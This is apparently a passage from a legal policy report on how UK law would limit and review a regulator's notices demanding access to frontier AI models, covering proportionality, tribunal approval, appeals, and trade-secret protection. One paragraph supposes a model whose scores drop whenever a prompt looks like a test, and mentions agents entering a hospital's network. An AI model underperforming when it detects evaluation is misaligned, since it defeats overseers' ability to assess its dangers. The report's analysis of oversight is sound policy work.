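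The government could rely on *M.N. and Others v Belgium* (2020) to argue that a developer abroad is outside the UK's jurisdiction. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium did not bring a Syrian family within its jurisdiction merely by refusing the visas they had requested at its embassy in Beirut. A notice ordering a company to act in Oregon is also a decision in one country that affects someone in another. The developer would reply that the regulator could fine it and take the money from funds it held in Britain. A UK court would probably let the developer raise Convention rights at least against that fine. If the notice went to the developer's London subsidiary, the subsidiary could rely on its own rights.

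### Clear limits on the power

An interference with Article 8 must be "in accordance with the law", and an interference with property must have a similar legal basis. An Act of Parliament does not meet this requirement if it lets officials use a power however they like. In *Re Gallagher* (2019), Lord Sumption treated this as a test that a law either passes or fails, with no balancing. If the law fails, the regulator cannot justify a notice issued under it by showing that the particular demand was sensible.

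Italy failed the test in *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025). Tax officials and revenue police had inspected the premises of 13 businesses, and in one case copied the data on a company's server. Local heads of the two services authorised the visits. Italian courts had held that authorisations for business premises did not need to give reasons, and several of those in this case cited only the revenue police's own initiative. The inspectors could take any document they considered relevant, even if it concerned a year they were not auditing. A business could challenge the inspection in the tax courts only if it led to a tax bill, which might take years.

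The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach because Italian law gave officials "unfettered discretion" and businesses no effective review. The Court accepted that tax authorities need fairly wide powers at the start of an audit. It was willing to accept that official guidelines could fill gaps in the legislation, but only if they bound the officials. Italy's guidelines were not binding, because an inspection was lawful even if the inspectors had ignored them.

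In *Italgomme*, the European Court of Human Rights told Italy that its law should require officials to justify each inspection against set criteria. The law should also prevent indiscriminate access, or at least stop officials from keeping and using unrelated material, and businesses should be able to get a quick, binding review before the audit ends. Italy passed a new provision later in 2025, but Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that it does not bring the law into line with the judgment.

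English judges have applied the same requirement to facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for scanning the faces of passers-by in Cardiff and comparing them with a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found a breach of Article 8 because the police's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. It did so even though it found no error in the lower court's finding that the scans of Bridges had been proportionate.

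For AI access, the equivalent questions are which models the regulator can test and how much access it can demand. A power to require "any access to any AI system that the regulator considers useful" would closely resemble the Italian law. A safer clause would specify the risks that the regulator may investigate and the models covered, perhaps defined by the computing power used to train them. It would also require the regulator to give reasons for the form of access it chose. The clause would not have to list individual tests, because the European Court of Human Rights accepts that legislation cannot provide for every eventuality.

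### The four questions in Bank Mellat

If the law is clear enough, the court considers whether the particular demand is proportionate. It asks four questions, which come from *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013):

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
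4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of those affected and the interests of the community?

Lord Reed wrote this version of the test in a minority judgment. The Court of Appeal later pointed out in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* that Lord Sumption, who gave the main majority judgment, did not disagree with any of it.

The Treasury had made an order against Bank Mellat because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank won on the lack of warning and, by five votes to four, on proportionality, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*. The Treasury had singled out one bank for a risk that Lord Sumption thought was inherent in international banking, while it dealt with comparable Iranian banks through ordinary sanctions and warnings. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes his conclusion that the order was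 "irrational in its incidence" and disproportionate to anything it could be expected to achieve.

A developer could use this argument if the regulator demanded model weights only from companies with offices in London, while a rival with no British office sold an equally capable model to British customers. The regulator would need to explain why it had treated them differently. It would have a good explanation if tests showed that the London company's model was more dangerous, but not if its only reason was that the company was easier to reach.

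Lord Reed warned that a judge can almost always think of a slightly milder measure, so the third question cannot require the mildest one imaginable. A milder alternative also has to work. If AISI had a week to find out whether a model could attack hospital networks, a less intrusive method that took three months would not be a real alternative.

### A copy of a shared server

The closest precedent for a demand for model weights is probably *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), in which tax officials wanted a copy of an entire server. They were auditing Bernh Larsen Holding, which shared the server with several other companies. In March 2004, the company gave the officials access to the server and offered them the passwords, but refused to let them copy everything on it. Kver, which owned the server, also refused. In response, the tax office announced that it would audit Kver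 too.

As a compromise, the officials took a backup tape and sealed it while the companies complained to the national tax directorate, which withdrew the audit of Kver. Only a small part of the tape's 112,316 files concerned the original audit. The others included private emails and documents belonging to other companies.

Norway's Supreme Court ruled for the officials by four votes to one, and the European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to two that there was no breach of Article 8. The European Court agreed that the order had interfered with the companies' "home" and "correspondence", even though the officials had not forced their way in. A developer could therefore argue that an order to open a server in its London office interferes with its "home", whatever the server contains.

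The companies argued that the tax law let officials "review" an archive but did not mention taking a copy away. The majority accepted the Norwegian courts' wider interpretation. A British court might be stricter, so an AI Act should expressly allow a notice to demand a copy of a model rather than rely on a general power to inspect one.

The majority thought the safeguards made the order proportionate, even though no judge had approved it in advance. According to the judgment on the legal website lagen.nu, Bernh Larsen Holding had a year's warning of the audit, and the officials sealed the tape as soon as the companies complained. The companies could have a representative present when the officials opened it. The officials also had to return irrelevant documents as soon as possible and delete their copy when they had finished. The majority added that the companies had partly created the problem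 by mixing their files on one server.

These safeguards also help explain why Norway won and Italy lost, although neither country required a judge's approval. Norwegian law limited the officials to material relevant to one taxpayer, and the complaint stopped them from reading the tape until the courts had ruled. The Italian businesses had no comparable way to stop an inspection.

The two dissenting judges thought the officials could have achieved the same result by examining the server at the companies' offices. Making a copy was "probably more convenient", but in their view this did not justify taking so much unrelated material. They also noted that electronic data can spread far more easily than paper. The companies had argued that fewer than one in ten on-site audits ended with officials taking electronic documents away, which suggested that a copy was rarely necessary.

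The majority's reasoning would help an AI regulator more with documents than with model weights. A seal stops officials from reading a tape, but someone could still steal the tape and break the seal. Officials can return irrelevant emails and keep the rest, but they cannot divide a model's weights into relevant and irrelevant parts. The developer also would not have created the problem by mixing its files with someone else's.

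The judgment gives the developer a useful argument on request 6. No employee had complained about the tape, but the court still took account of the companies' interest in protecting their employees' privacy. The developer could likewise defend the privacy of customers who did not know that the regulator wanted their conversations. Private phones raise a similar issue for request 4, since engineers may have used them to discuss the incident. *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones*, by Raa and Matre, reports a two-to-one decision from April 2026 that allows tax officials to copy a personal phone in certain circumstances if it probably contains business information.

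### How far judges defer to ministers

Courts decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, but they give weight to ministers' views on security and foreign policy. The leading case is *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Foreign Secretary froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman. The Transport Secretary detained a yacht, the *Phi*, in London because its ultimate owner had connections with Russia. The Supreme Court upheld the asset freeze by four to one and the yacht's detention unanimously.

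The majority gave ministers a "wide margin of appreciation" on all four questions. It reasoned that ministers have a special constitutional responsibility for responding to the invasion and are better placed than a court to judge what might influence Russia. Ministers only had to show that each measure might plausibly contribute to the combined effect of the sanctions. The majority accepted that the freeze had a drastic effect on Shvidler's family but, as Blackstone Chambers note, it regarded the licensing system, which lets people use frozen money for approved purposes, as a "safety valve".

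Lord Leggatt would have ruled for Shvidler. He thought the government's evidence did not show even a rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and restraining Russia. He also objected to deference on the fourth question, because ministers would then be judging whether their own decision was fair. He wrote that judges who deferred to ministers on this were "abdicating their responsibility".

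Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) defends the majority against part of this criticism by arguing that the judges did assess the balance themselves. But the article also criticises the phrase "margin of appreciation", which belongs to the European court and wrongly suggests an area of decision-making that British judges cannot review.

The case shows why a developer should propose an alternative to the regulator's demand. According to Mondaq's *The UK's hard line on sanctions*, the Supreme Court dealt with less intrusive measures in one paragraph because neither challenger could suggest any. A developer that objects to handing over its weights should offer testing at a specific site and date, and list what testers could do there.

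Courts would probably defer less to an AI regulator than they did to the Foreign Secretary. Judges would respect AISI's technical opinion on whether a particular test could reveal a dangerous ability. They would be more confident in judging the effect on the developer, because courts often assess commercial losses. They would defer more if a minister made the demand on national security grounds, for instance because intelligence suggested a hostile state planned to steal the model. Even then, they would probably examine the evidence closely, since Lord Sumption required "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence" in *Bank Mellat*, which also concerned national security (UK Human Rights Blog, *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013).

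In *Shvidler*, the judges considered evidence from after the original decisions, because ministers had kept the sanctions under review. A regulator that obtained a model's weights might likewise have to explain why it still needed them six months later.

### Three ways to test the same model

The regulator could ask for query access alone, or ask to inspect the model in a secure facility that the developer controls, rather than ask for a copy of the weights.

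| Method | What testers can do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send prompts and study the responses, while the developer runs the model and may be able to see the prompts | Some computing time, and secrecy about how an unreleased model behaves |
| Developer's secure facility | Retrain a temporary copy and measure the model's internal activity, without taking the weights away | Computing and staff time, and some secrecy about how the model works |
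| Copy held by government | Retrain and examine the model without the developer watching or ending the session | Control over who can run, alter or lose the model |

All three methods would normally pass the first two *Bank Mellat* questions. Preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons is an important aim, and each method could help to achieve it. A copy might fail the second question if the government lacked the software or specialised chips to run the model, because it would then hold a dangerous file that it could not test.

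The third question depends on what the regulator wants to learn. Testers need only query access to learn what an ordinary customer could do with the released model. It is harder to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could retrain the model to bring out abilities that prompts do not reveal. The regulator therefore has to state its aim precisely. If it said only that it wanted to "understand the model", a court could not tell whether query access was inadequate, and might decide that the regulator had not justified further access.

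### When the regulator could ask for more

Suppose AISI starts with query access to a version without safeguards, and the model does badly at hacking. The regulator would have a good reason to seek deeper access if the model's scores fell whenever a prompt looked like a test, or if a little retraining had made a similar model much better at hacking. Testers might be unable to resolve either concern with prompts alone, so the regulator could demand time in the developer's facility, where testers could retrain the model and examine its internal activity. A general wish to be more certain would not justify this demand, and the developer could still object to a month of access if a week would be enough.

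To justify a copy, the regulator would have to show what testers could not do in the facility. For example, the tests might use secret intelligence that the developer's staff must not see. Or the developer might have ended earlier sessions whenever the results looked bad, or given testers a weaker model than the one it planned to release. Convenience would be a much weaker reason. The regulator could cite the *Bernh Larsen* majority, which accepted arguments about efficiency, but losing a frontier model would be far more dangerous than losing the tax officials' tape.

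Even on those facts, a measure less intrusive than taking a copy of the model might be enough. For secret tests, the government could install its own locked computer in the developer's building, load the model onto it and wipe the computer afterwards. If the regulator feared that the developer would delete the version involved in an incident, it could order the developer to preserve that version.

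The developer cannot defeat the demand by offering a form of access that does not work. If it let two testers into its facility for one afternoon and forbade retraining, a court would probably find that the offer could not achieve the regulator's aim. An alternative can also become unworkable for reasons outside the developer's control. If the US government barred British testers from American sites, they could no longer test the model at the developer's facility there. Providing a copy might not work either, since the US government would presumably also block the export of the weights.

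The fourth question is unusual here because the theft of a government copy would harm the public as well as the developer. A thief could use the model for the attacks that the testing was meant to prevent. The regulator would therefore need evidence that its security was at least as good as the developer's, and that the likely benefit of the tests outweighed the risk of storing the weights in a second place. Without that evidence, a court would probably find a demand for a copy disproportionate, even if it would uphold a demand for testing in the facility.

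The result of the proportionality test could depend on the terms on which the government held the copy. AISI would have a much stronger case for keeping the weights on an isolated machine for two weeks, with a record of every use and proof of deletion, than for keeping them indefinitely in case they became useful. It could also load the weights only when the tests were ready to run, so that there was less time in which they could be stolen.

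## Approval before a notice and appeal after it

UK law sometimes lets the regulator decide for itself whether it needs a copy of a model's weights, and sometimes requires a tribunal or a judge to agree before a notice demanding the copy becomes binding. The recipient can usually challenge the notice afterwards, but the challenge may be of little use if the recipient has to comply while waiting for a ruling.

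### A regulator acting alone

Most access notices need no approval from outside the body that issues them. At the Serious Fraud Office, Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's Office, an authorised official decides what to ask for and sends the notice. Ofcom often sends a draft first so that the company can point out problems, for example that it does not hold the data in the form requested. HMRC can demand documents about a taxpayer's own affairs without a tribunal's approval.

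An AI regulator with this kind of power could send the sample notice within hours of learning about a dangerous model. But no one outside the regulator would read the notice before the developer received it. If request 2 was excessive, the developer would have to either persuade the regulator to change it or start a legal challenge.

### Tribunal approval for tax notices

Parliament was more cautious about demands to third parties, such as a bank that holds a taxpayer's records. Under Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008, HMRC normally needs either the taxpayer's agreement or the First-tier Tribunal's approval before making such a demand.

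To get approval, HMRC first writes to the bank, saying what it wants and inviting objections. HMRC must give the tribunal a summary of any objections it receives, and give the taxpayer a summary of its reasons for the request. The tribunal judge then decides whether HMRC is justified in sending the notice, after hearing only from HMRC. If the judge thinks that warning the bank or the taxpayer might prejudice the collection of tax, HMRC can skip the letter and the summaries.

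The leading case began with a request from the Australian Tax Office, which was investigating Mr Gould and Mr Leaver. According to Tax Journal's *Third party notices and representations*, the office believed that several UK companies were really managed from Australia and that substantial tax had gone unpaid there. It wanted records from three banks and from Lubbock Fine, an accountancy firm that had provided the companies' nominee directors. HMRC sent its letters and the tribunal approved the notices. Derrin Brothers Properties and others then sought judicial review, complaining that they had no chance to put their case to the tribunal.

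The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Derrin Brothers* (2016) (Craggs, 2016, *Court of Appeal confirms validity of third party information notices*). The court treated the approval as a check on an investigation at an early stage. A hearing with both sides present would have turned that check into a dispute, delayed the investigation and perhaps revealed too much to the people under suspicion.

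Three companies later tried to attend an approval hearing. The Upper Tribunal's *XYZ and 17 Individuals v HMRC* (2020) records that they had asked the First-tier Tribunal to order HMRC to close its enquiries into their tax, while HMRC had asked it to approve notices to 17 individuals. The First-tier Tribunal held that neither the taxpayers nor the recipients could attend the hearing, according to Ross Martin's *Schedule 36 notices no right for third parties to attend hearing*. Ross Martin's *Third party information notice hearing must remain private* reports that in *Kandore* (2021) the Court of Appeal agreed that the tribunal had no power to let the taxpayers take part, and thought a public hearing would be inappropriate.

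Tribunal approval also removes the recipient's right of appeal. A bank can normally appeal against a third-party notice if complying would be unduly onerous, but once the tribunal has approved the notice, the bank can challenge it only by judicial review.

A regulator that uses the wrong procedure may be unable to enforce its penalties. In November 2012 HMRC sent a notice to PML, a firm that ran service companies for its clients. HMRC considered it a notice about PML's own tax; a notice about the clients' tax would have needed approval or consent first. HMRC was unhappy with the reply and imposed daily penalties. According to the Court of Appeal (2018), the tribunal found the notice invalid, so HMRC could not enforce them.

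Since 2021 HMRC has no longer needed agreement from the tribunal or the customer to demand the customer's records from a bank or other financial institution. Parliament made this change partly because approvals were delaying Britain's answers to foreign tax authorities.

The reasons for excluding recipients in *Derrin* are weaker for frontier AI. The developer would usually know about the demand already, and there would be no suspect to tip off unless the regulator feared that somebody would delete the logs. The developer would also know best whether a milder form of access would work. If an AI Act copied Schedule 36, the judge would see only the regulator's summary of the developer's offer of a secure testing facility. The Act could improve on this by letting the developer send its objections directly to the judge.

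### A minister and a Judicial Commissioner

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that the notice requires the company to develop and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not authorise surveillance. That help can include removing encryption the company has applied.

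According to a Home Office paper on the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, the minister must consult the company before giving it a notice for the first time. If the minister goes ahead, a Judicial Commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must approve the decision before the notice becomes binding. The Home Office calls this a "double-lock".

The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the notice is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court would apply in a judicial review. The commissioner must also take enough care to meet the Act's duties to protect privacy. A commissioner who refuses to approve the notice must give written reasons, but the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the other commissioners, to approve it. The commissioners' office, IPCO, has published guidance on how they approach similar decisions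 about warrants.

A company that objects has 28 days to refer all or part of the notice back to the minister. The minister must consult the Technical Advisory Board about the technical requirements and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner about proportionality. Both must let the company and the minister give evidence. The minister then confirms, varies or revokes the notice, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve any decision to confirm or vary it.

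The minister is therefore reviewing their own decision, which makes the outside approval more important. The board also corrects a weakness of the tax procedure, because it has independent members as well as members from industry and government, in equal numbers as far as practicable. A similar board for AI could advise a judge on whether testers need the weights or whether query access would be enough. AISI could not give independent advice on that question if it wanted the weights for its own tests.

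The company does not have to comply with the disputed part of the notice during the review. But since June 2025, the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* has barred it from making changes that would reduce the help it can already give. The *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* regulations (2025) allow 180 days for the review. The minister can extend this only if the company and a Judicial Commissioner agree. Notices also lapse after two years unless the minister renews them with a commissioner's approval.

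This standstill works for telecommunications companies because investigators keep whatever access they had. An AI regulator that had never seen a model would have no access to keep, so an equivalent rule would have to preserve the model and its logs, and perhaps delay its release.

### Apple's encryption case

In January 2025 the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, gave Apple a technical capability notice, according to Computer Weekly's *Apple encryption legal challenge heard behind closed doors* (2025). The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices. The Washington Post reported the notice on 7 February, even though the Act forbids recipients to reveal a notice without permission. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

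The parties spent much of the first year arguing about secrecy. The Home Secretary wanted to hide even the existence of the case. A day-long hearing took place in March while journalists and campaigners waited outside, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected her position in April. That July it planned a seven-day public hearing on "assumed facts", in which the judges would hear legal arguments as if the reported notice existed, without anyone confirming that it did. Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025) reported that the hearing would take place early in 2026.

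The Home Office's first notice to Apple sought access to users' data anywhere in the world, according to a court filing cited in the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued a second order in September. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* says that this order covers only users in Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances".

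Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, ten months after the order if the order's reported date is right. That would have been long enough for a full review, but the secrecy rule would stop Apple from saying whether it had asked for one.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed on 19 November, in a ruling on a preliminary question, that Apple had received a notice. It rejected the Home Secretary's argument that confirming the notice would damage national security. Her witness had said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" it. Keenan and Basri say that no UK court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

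The ruling shows how closely judges can examine a claim of secrecy. The tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose anything that would harm national security, and it normally accepts the minister's assessment of harm unless that assessment is irrational or legally flawed. But judges must be confident in how officials prepared the assessment. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Secretary said an investigation had found no government source for the press reports, but gave no details of it. She also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any damage.

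The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a trial in the first half of 2027, at least two years after the first notice. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026) lists Apple's five arguments. The tribunal is due to hear three of them in public: that the government cannot order interception abroad, that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers, and that the government did not consult Apple enough. It will hear the argument about proportionality in private, without the campaign groups that brought a parallel claim. Apple also says the government treated it differently from other companies, and the tribunal will hear that argument in a closed session without Apple. At the September hearing, a barrister appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of the parties who were excluded.

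If the government followed the Act, a Judicial Commissioner approved the first notice. The notice still seems to have lasted less than a year once the US government objected, and no court ever ruled on it. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI regulator, because independent approval did not protect the notice from diplomatic pressure. It is also discouraging for developers, because Apple has spent most of two years without a ruling on the main question.

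### Three kinds of challenge

The Data Protection Act 2018 gives recipients the strongest appeal, because the First-tier Tribunal can replace the Information Commissioner's notice with a different one. A recipient normally does not have to answer an information notice until the time for appealing has passed, which is usually 28 days. An appeal suspends the duty to comply until the tribunal decides.

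The Commissioner can avoid this delay by stating in the notice that the matter is urgent and explaining why. An information notice can then require answers after 24 hours. An assessment notice, which lets officials inspect systems and watch how a company handles data, can require compliance after seven days, or sooner if the Commissioner reasonably suspects a breach and gives reasons. The recipient can still appeal, but must comply in the meantime unless a court removes the urgent deadline.

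A company that receives an information notice under the Online Safety Act 2023 can appeal to the Upper Tribunal only after Ofcom formally decides that the company broke the Act or fines it. The tribunal applies judicial review principles, so it can quash the decision and send it back to Ofcom but cannot substitute its own. Nothing suspends the original notice. Ofcom has no separate urgent procedure and mostly does not need one, because it sets the deadline for responding.

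Parliament chose the same standard for telecoms in 2017. Until then a tribunal could reconsider the merits of Ofcom's decisions about telecoms companies, and ministers thought this made appeals slow and expensive.

Where a statute gives no right of appeal, as with the Serious Fraud Office's section 2 notices, the company must seek judicial review. The claim does not suspend the notice, but the High Court can suspend it by an interim order, within hours if necessary. The judge considers whether the company has an arguable case and whether granting the order would cause more harm than refusing it. The public interest in letting officials do their work counts against the company.

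Secret evidence is easiest to handle in the High Court, which can hold closed hearings under the Justice and Security Act 2013. That Act does not cover the First-tier Tribunal or the Upper Tribunal. Their own rules let a judge read material that one side cannot see, and the First-tier Tribunal often uses this power in freedom of information cases, where the dispute is over whether to release the document. Withholding a document from a company would be harder to justify if that document was the reason for demanding its model. An AI Act that sent appeals to a tribunal should therefore specify how the tribunal will handle intelligence and who will speak for the developer when it is excluded.

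An appeal on the merits would help a developer most with technical disagreements, such as how many days of testing are enough. The standard of review matters less for a demand for a model's weights, because any court would have to judge for itself whether that demand is proportionate.

### Three weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 21 days, and the regulator serves request 1 today, asking for ten days of query access. If the AI Act copied the ordinary timetable for information notices under the Data Protection Act, the duty to comply would not start for 28 days. The developer could release the model a week before that duty began, without appealing. The timetable for technical capability notices would be longer still, with 28 days to ask for a review and another 180 to complete it.

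Under Ofcom's model, the testers would get access on time, but they would finish before any judge had reviewed the notice. That is tolerable for query access, because the regulator could delete the results if the developer later won, but not for request 2, because a court cannot undo the theft of a copy that the government should never have had.

One answer is to hear the case quickly. UK courts can work fast when they have to. On 28 August 2019 the government announced that it would suspend Parliament, and by 24 September the case had gone through the High Court and the Supreme Court had ruled the suspension unlawful. The courts cannot give every AI notice that priority, so the Act would need to set deadlines. If the developer had to object by day 3 and a specialist tribunal ruled by day 8, testers could work from day 9 to day 18, and the regulator would have three days left to act on what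 they found. The judge would have to settle a difficult technical argument in under a week, probably with help from an expert panel.

Testing could also begin before anyone approved it. The Investigatory Powers Act allows this for urgent warrants, though not for technical capability notices. A Judicial Commissioner must decide whether to approve an urgent warrant by the end of the third working day after the minister issues it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the commissioner can order the destruction of what investigators collected. An AI regulator could start query access on day 1 under a similar rule.

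A third possibility is to run the tests but seal the results until the tribunal rules. No UK statute appears to provide for this in product testing, but there are precedents for sealing evidence. Under the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001, if someone asks a judge to return seized property because it contains legally privileged or certain other protected material, the police may have to keep it unexamined until the judge decides. In civil cases, courts sometimes order that a defendant's computer be copied and the copy left with an independent expert, to preserve the evidence while the parties argue over who may read it.

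Sealing would work well for a fixed set of automated tests but badly for the most valuable kind of testing, in which a specialist reads each response to decide what to try next and so inevitably learns the results. AISI could keep the results from the regulator for a few days, but it would need permission to unseal them early if the model turned out to be seriously dangerous. Otherwise the developer might release the model before the regulator learned of the danger.

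The last option is to delay the release rather than rush the test. Britain already does something like this with mergers. In 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Facebook to keep its business separate from Giphy, which it had bought, while the authority investigated. Facebook challenged the order and lost, and in 2021 the authority fined it £50.5 million for failing to report fully on its compliance. An interim order against an AI release would preserve the regulator's chance to test the model without forcing the developer to hand over anything before a ruling.

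The developer would lose sales during the delay, perhaps many if a rival released first. A private company that asks for an injunction usually has to promise to compensate the other side if it loses at trial. In *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a public authority enforcing the law does not normally have to make that promise. A developer could therefore win its case and still have no way to recover the lost sales, unless the AI Act provided for compensation. A short maximum period, such as 14 days unless a judge extends it, would limit these losses.

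The Act could set a different rule for each request in the sample notice. Query access could go ahead during an appeal, with a ruling within days. The demand for weights could always wait for the tribunal, provided the developer had to preserve the model. The incident records in request 4 could go to an independent barrister under seal, but the regulator would need the records at once if agents were still active on somebody's computers. The developer could keep the customer logs, under an order not to delete them, until a judge had decided how many the regulator could see.

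## Protection of commercially sensitive material

A company can seldom refuse an access notice on the ground that complying would reveal commercial secrets. HMRC can demand a firm's pricing formula and Ofcom can demand details of its algorithms, although neither could demand a solicitor's letter about them. UK law mostly protects the company afterwards, by limiting what officials can do with the material. After any appeal, a developer that had complied with the sample notice would depend on the rules binding the regulator, AISI and anyone else who saw its secrets.

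A few Acts add some protection at an earlier stage. The Serious Fraud Office cannot use section 2 of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 to make a bank break its duty of confidence to a customer unless the customer consents or the SFO's director, or a designated official, authorises the demand. With that authorisation, the bank must answer. Secrecy is also relevant to proportionality, which is the developer's best argument for withholding the weights in request 2.

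### What counts as a trade secret

Under the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

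The weights of an unreleased model would normally meet all three conditions. They would remain secret even after the developer started selling access to the model, because customers see only the model's responses. But if a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese companies do, they are no longer secret. A developer could also lose protection through careless security, for example by letting dozens of contractors keep copies on their own laptops.

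Training methods are a less clear case, because researchers have published many of the techniques that developers use. But the definition of a trade secret also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components. A training method can therefore be secret even if every technique in it has been published, as long as nobody outside the company knows the proportions or order in which the developer combines them.

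Some of the unpublished test results in request 3 would qualify more easily than others. A record of 40 failed attempts to improve a model has commercial value because it is secret, since a rival who read it could avoid the same mistakes. A result showing that the model explains how to make a nerve agent would damage sales if it came out, but that is not quite the same as having commercial value because it is secret. The ordinary law of confidence might still protect the result, because it does not require commercial value.

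The courts will not protect confidential material if the public interest in publishing it is strong enough. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave the Daily Express internal papers that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish because a faulty machine could lead to innocent drivers being convicted. An AI developer that tried to suppress evidence of a serious danger to the public would face the same argument.

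The definition of a trade secret does not determine whether the regulator can see the material. The 2018 Regulations implement an EU directive that expressly preserves laws requiring companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. The definition matters more when someone asks the regulator to publish the material, or when the developer sues over a leak.

### The duty on officials who hold compelled information

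Officials who obtain confidential information under a legal power generally cannot use it for other purposes. The rule is named after *Marcel v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1992). Police investigating an alleged property fraud had seized documents, and a party to a civil case about the same dealings wanted them. The Court of Appeal held that the police could not volunteer the documents to help a private litigant, but would have to produce them if subpoenaed.

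The Supreme Court applied the rule to HMRC, the tax authority, in a case about Patrick McKenna, whose company, Ingenious Media, had promoted film investment schemes that used a tax relief. In June 2012 David Hartnett, HMRC's Permanent Secretary for Tax, spoke off the record to two journalists from The Times. A week later the newspaper quoted an unnamed senior official who called McKenna "a big risk for us". It also reported that HMRC believed film schemes had helped investors avoid at least £5 billion in tax. HMRC had not yet formally decided whether to challenge the schemes.

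The Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 bans HMRC officials from disclosing information they hold, except "for the purposes of a function" of HMRC. Hartnett said that good relations with the press helped HMRC, and that the journalists might have told him about other avoidance schemes. The High Court and the Court of Appeal asked only whether he could rationally have thought so, and ruled for HMRC.

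The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Lord Toulson (2016), in *R (on the application of Ingenious Media Holdings plc and another)*, read the exception as covering only disclosures reasonably necessary for HMRC's primary function of assessing and collecting tax. He relied on the principle of legality, and added that the more general a statute's words are, the harder it is to show that Parliament meant to override a basic right. HMRC's reading would also have made several of the Act's more specific exceptions pointless. He rejected the idea that speaking off the record made a difference, since "every schoolchild knows that this is how secrets get passed on".

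The judgment also changed how closely courts examine a disclosure. Lord Toulson said that whether an official has broken a duty of confidence is normally for the court to decide on the facts, and that the official's view carries only some weight. So if an AI Act let the regulator disclose developers' information "for the purposes of its functions", an official who privately told a journalist that a model had failed a test could not defend the disclosure as a rational way to promote safety.

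Officials can still warn people who need to know. Lord Toulson cited *W v Egdell* (1990), in which lawyers for a patient in a secure hospital hired a psychiatrist to support the patient's application for discharge. The psychiatrist wrote a disturbing report. The patient withdrew the application, but the psychiatrist sent the report to the hospital anyway. The courts held that he was entitled to, because the hospital was responsible for the patient's care, but that he could not have sent it to someone with no such responsibility. By the same reasoning, AISI could tell a hospital that a developer's agents had entered its network and how to remove them, but it would have no reason to describe how the developer had trained them.

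Parliament can override the *Marcel* duty with clear words. If a statute requires or authorises officials to give information to a particular recipient, the duty of confidence does not stop them. The protection therefore depends mainly on how wide the Act's disclosure gateways are.

### Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002

Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 governs the disclosure of most of what the Competition and Markets Authority learns about companies, and it would be a reasonable model for an AI Act. Section 237 bans public authorities from disclosing information about a business if they obtained the information through their work under much of competition and consumer law. The ban lasts as long as the business exists, and does not cover information already lawfully made public.

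The authority can disclose the information with the consent of the business, to carry out its own statutory functions, or to help certain other bodies carry out theirs. Other statutory gateways allow disclosure for criminal investigations and trials, for some civil claims, and to overseas authorities. The overseas gateway, as Parliament passed it in 2002, required the authority to consider whether the matter was serious enough to justify disclosure and whether the other country's law protected people against self-incrimination.

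Before disclosing information through a gateway, the authority must consider the need to leave out, as far as practicable, commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm the business's legitimate interests. It must also consider how far disclosing that information is necessary. It only has to consider these points, and the business cannot veto disclosure.

Breaking the ban, or using the information for a purpose that Part 9 does not permit, is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The offence of improper use matters because the recipient may be careless even if the original authority was not. The HMRC offence that Lord Toulson described is milder in that it gives officials a defence if they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful.

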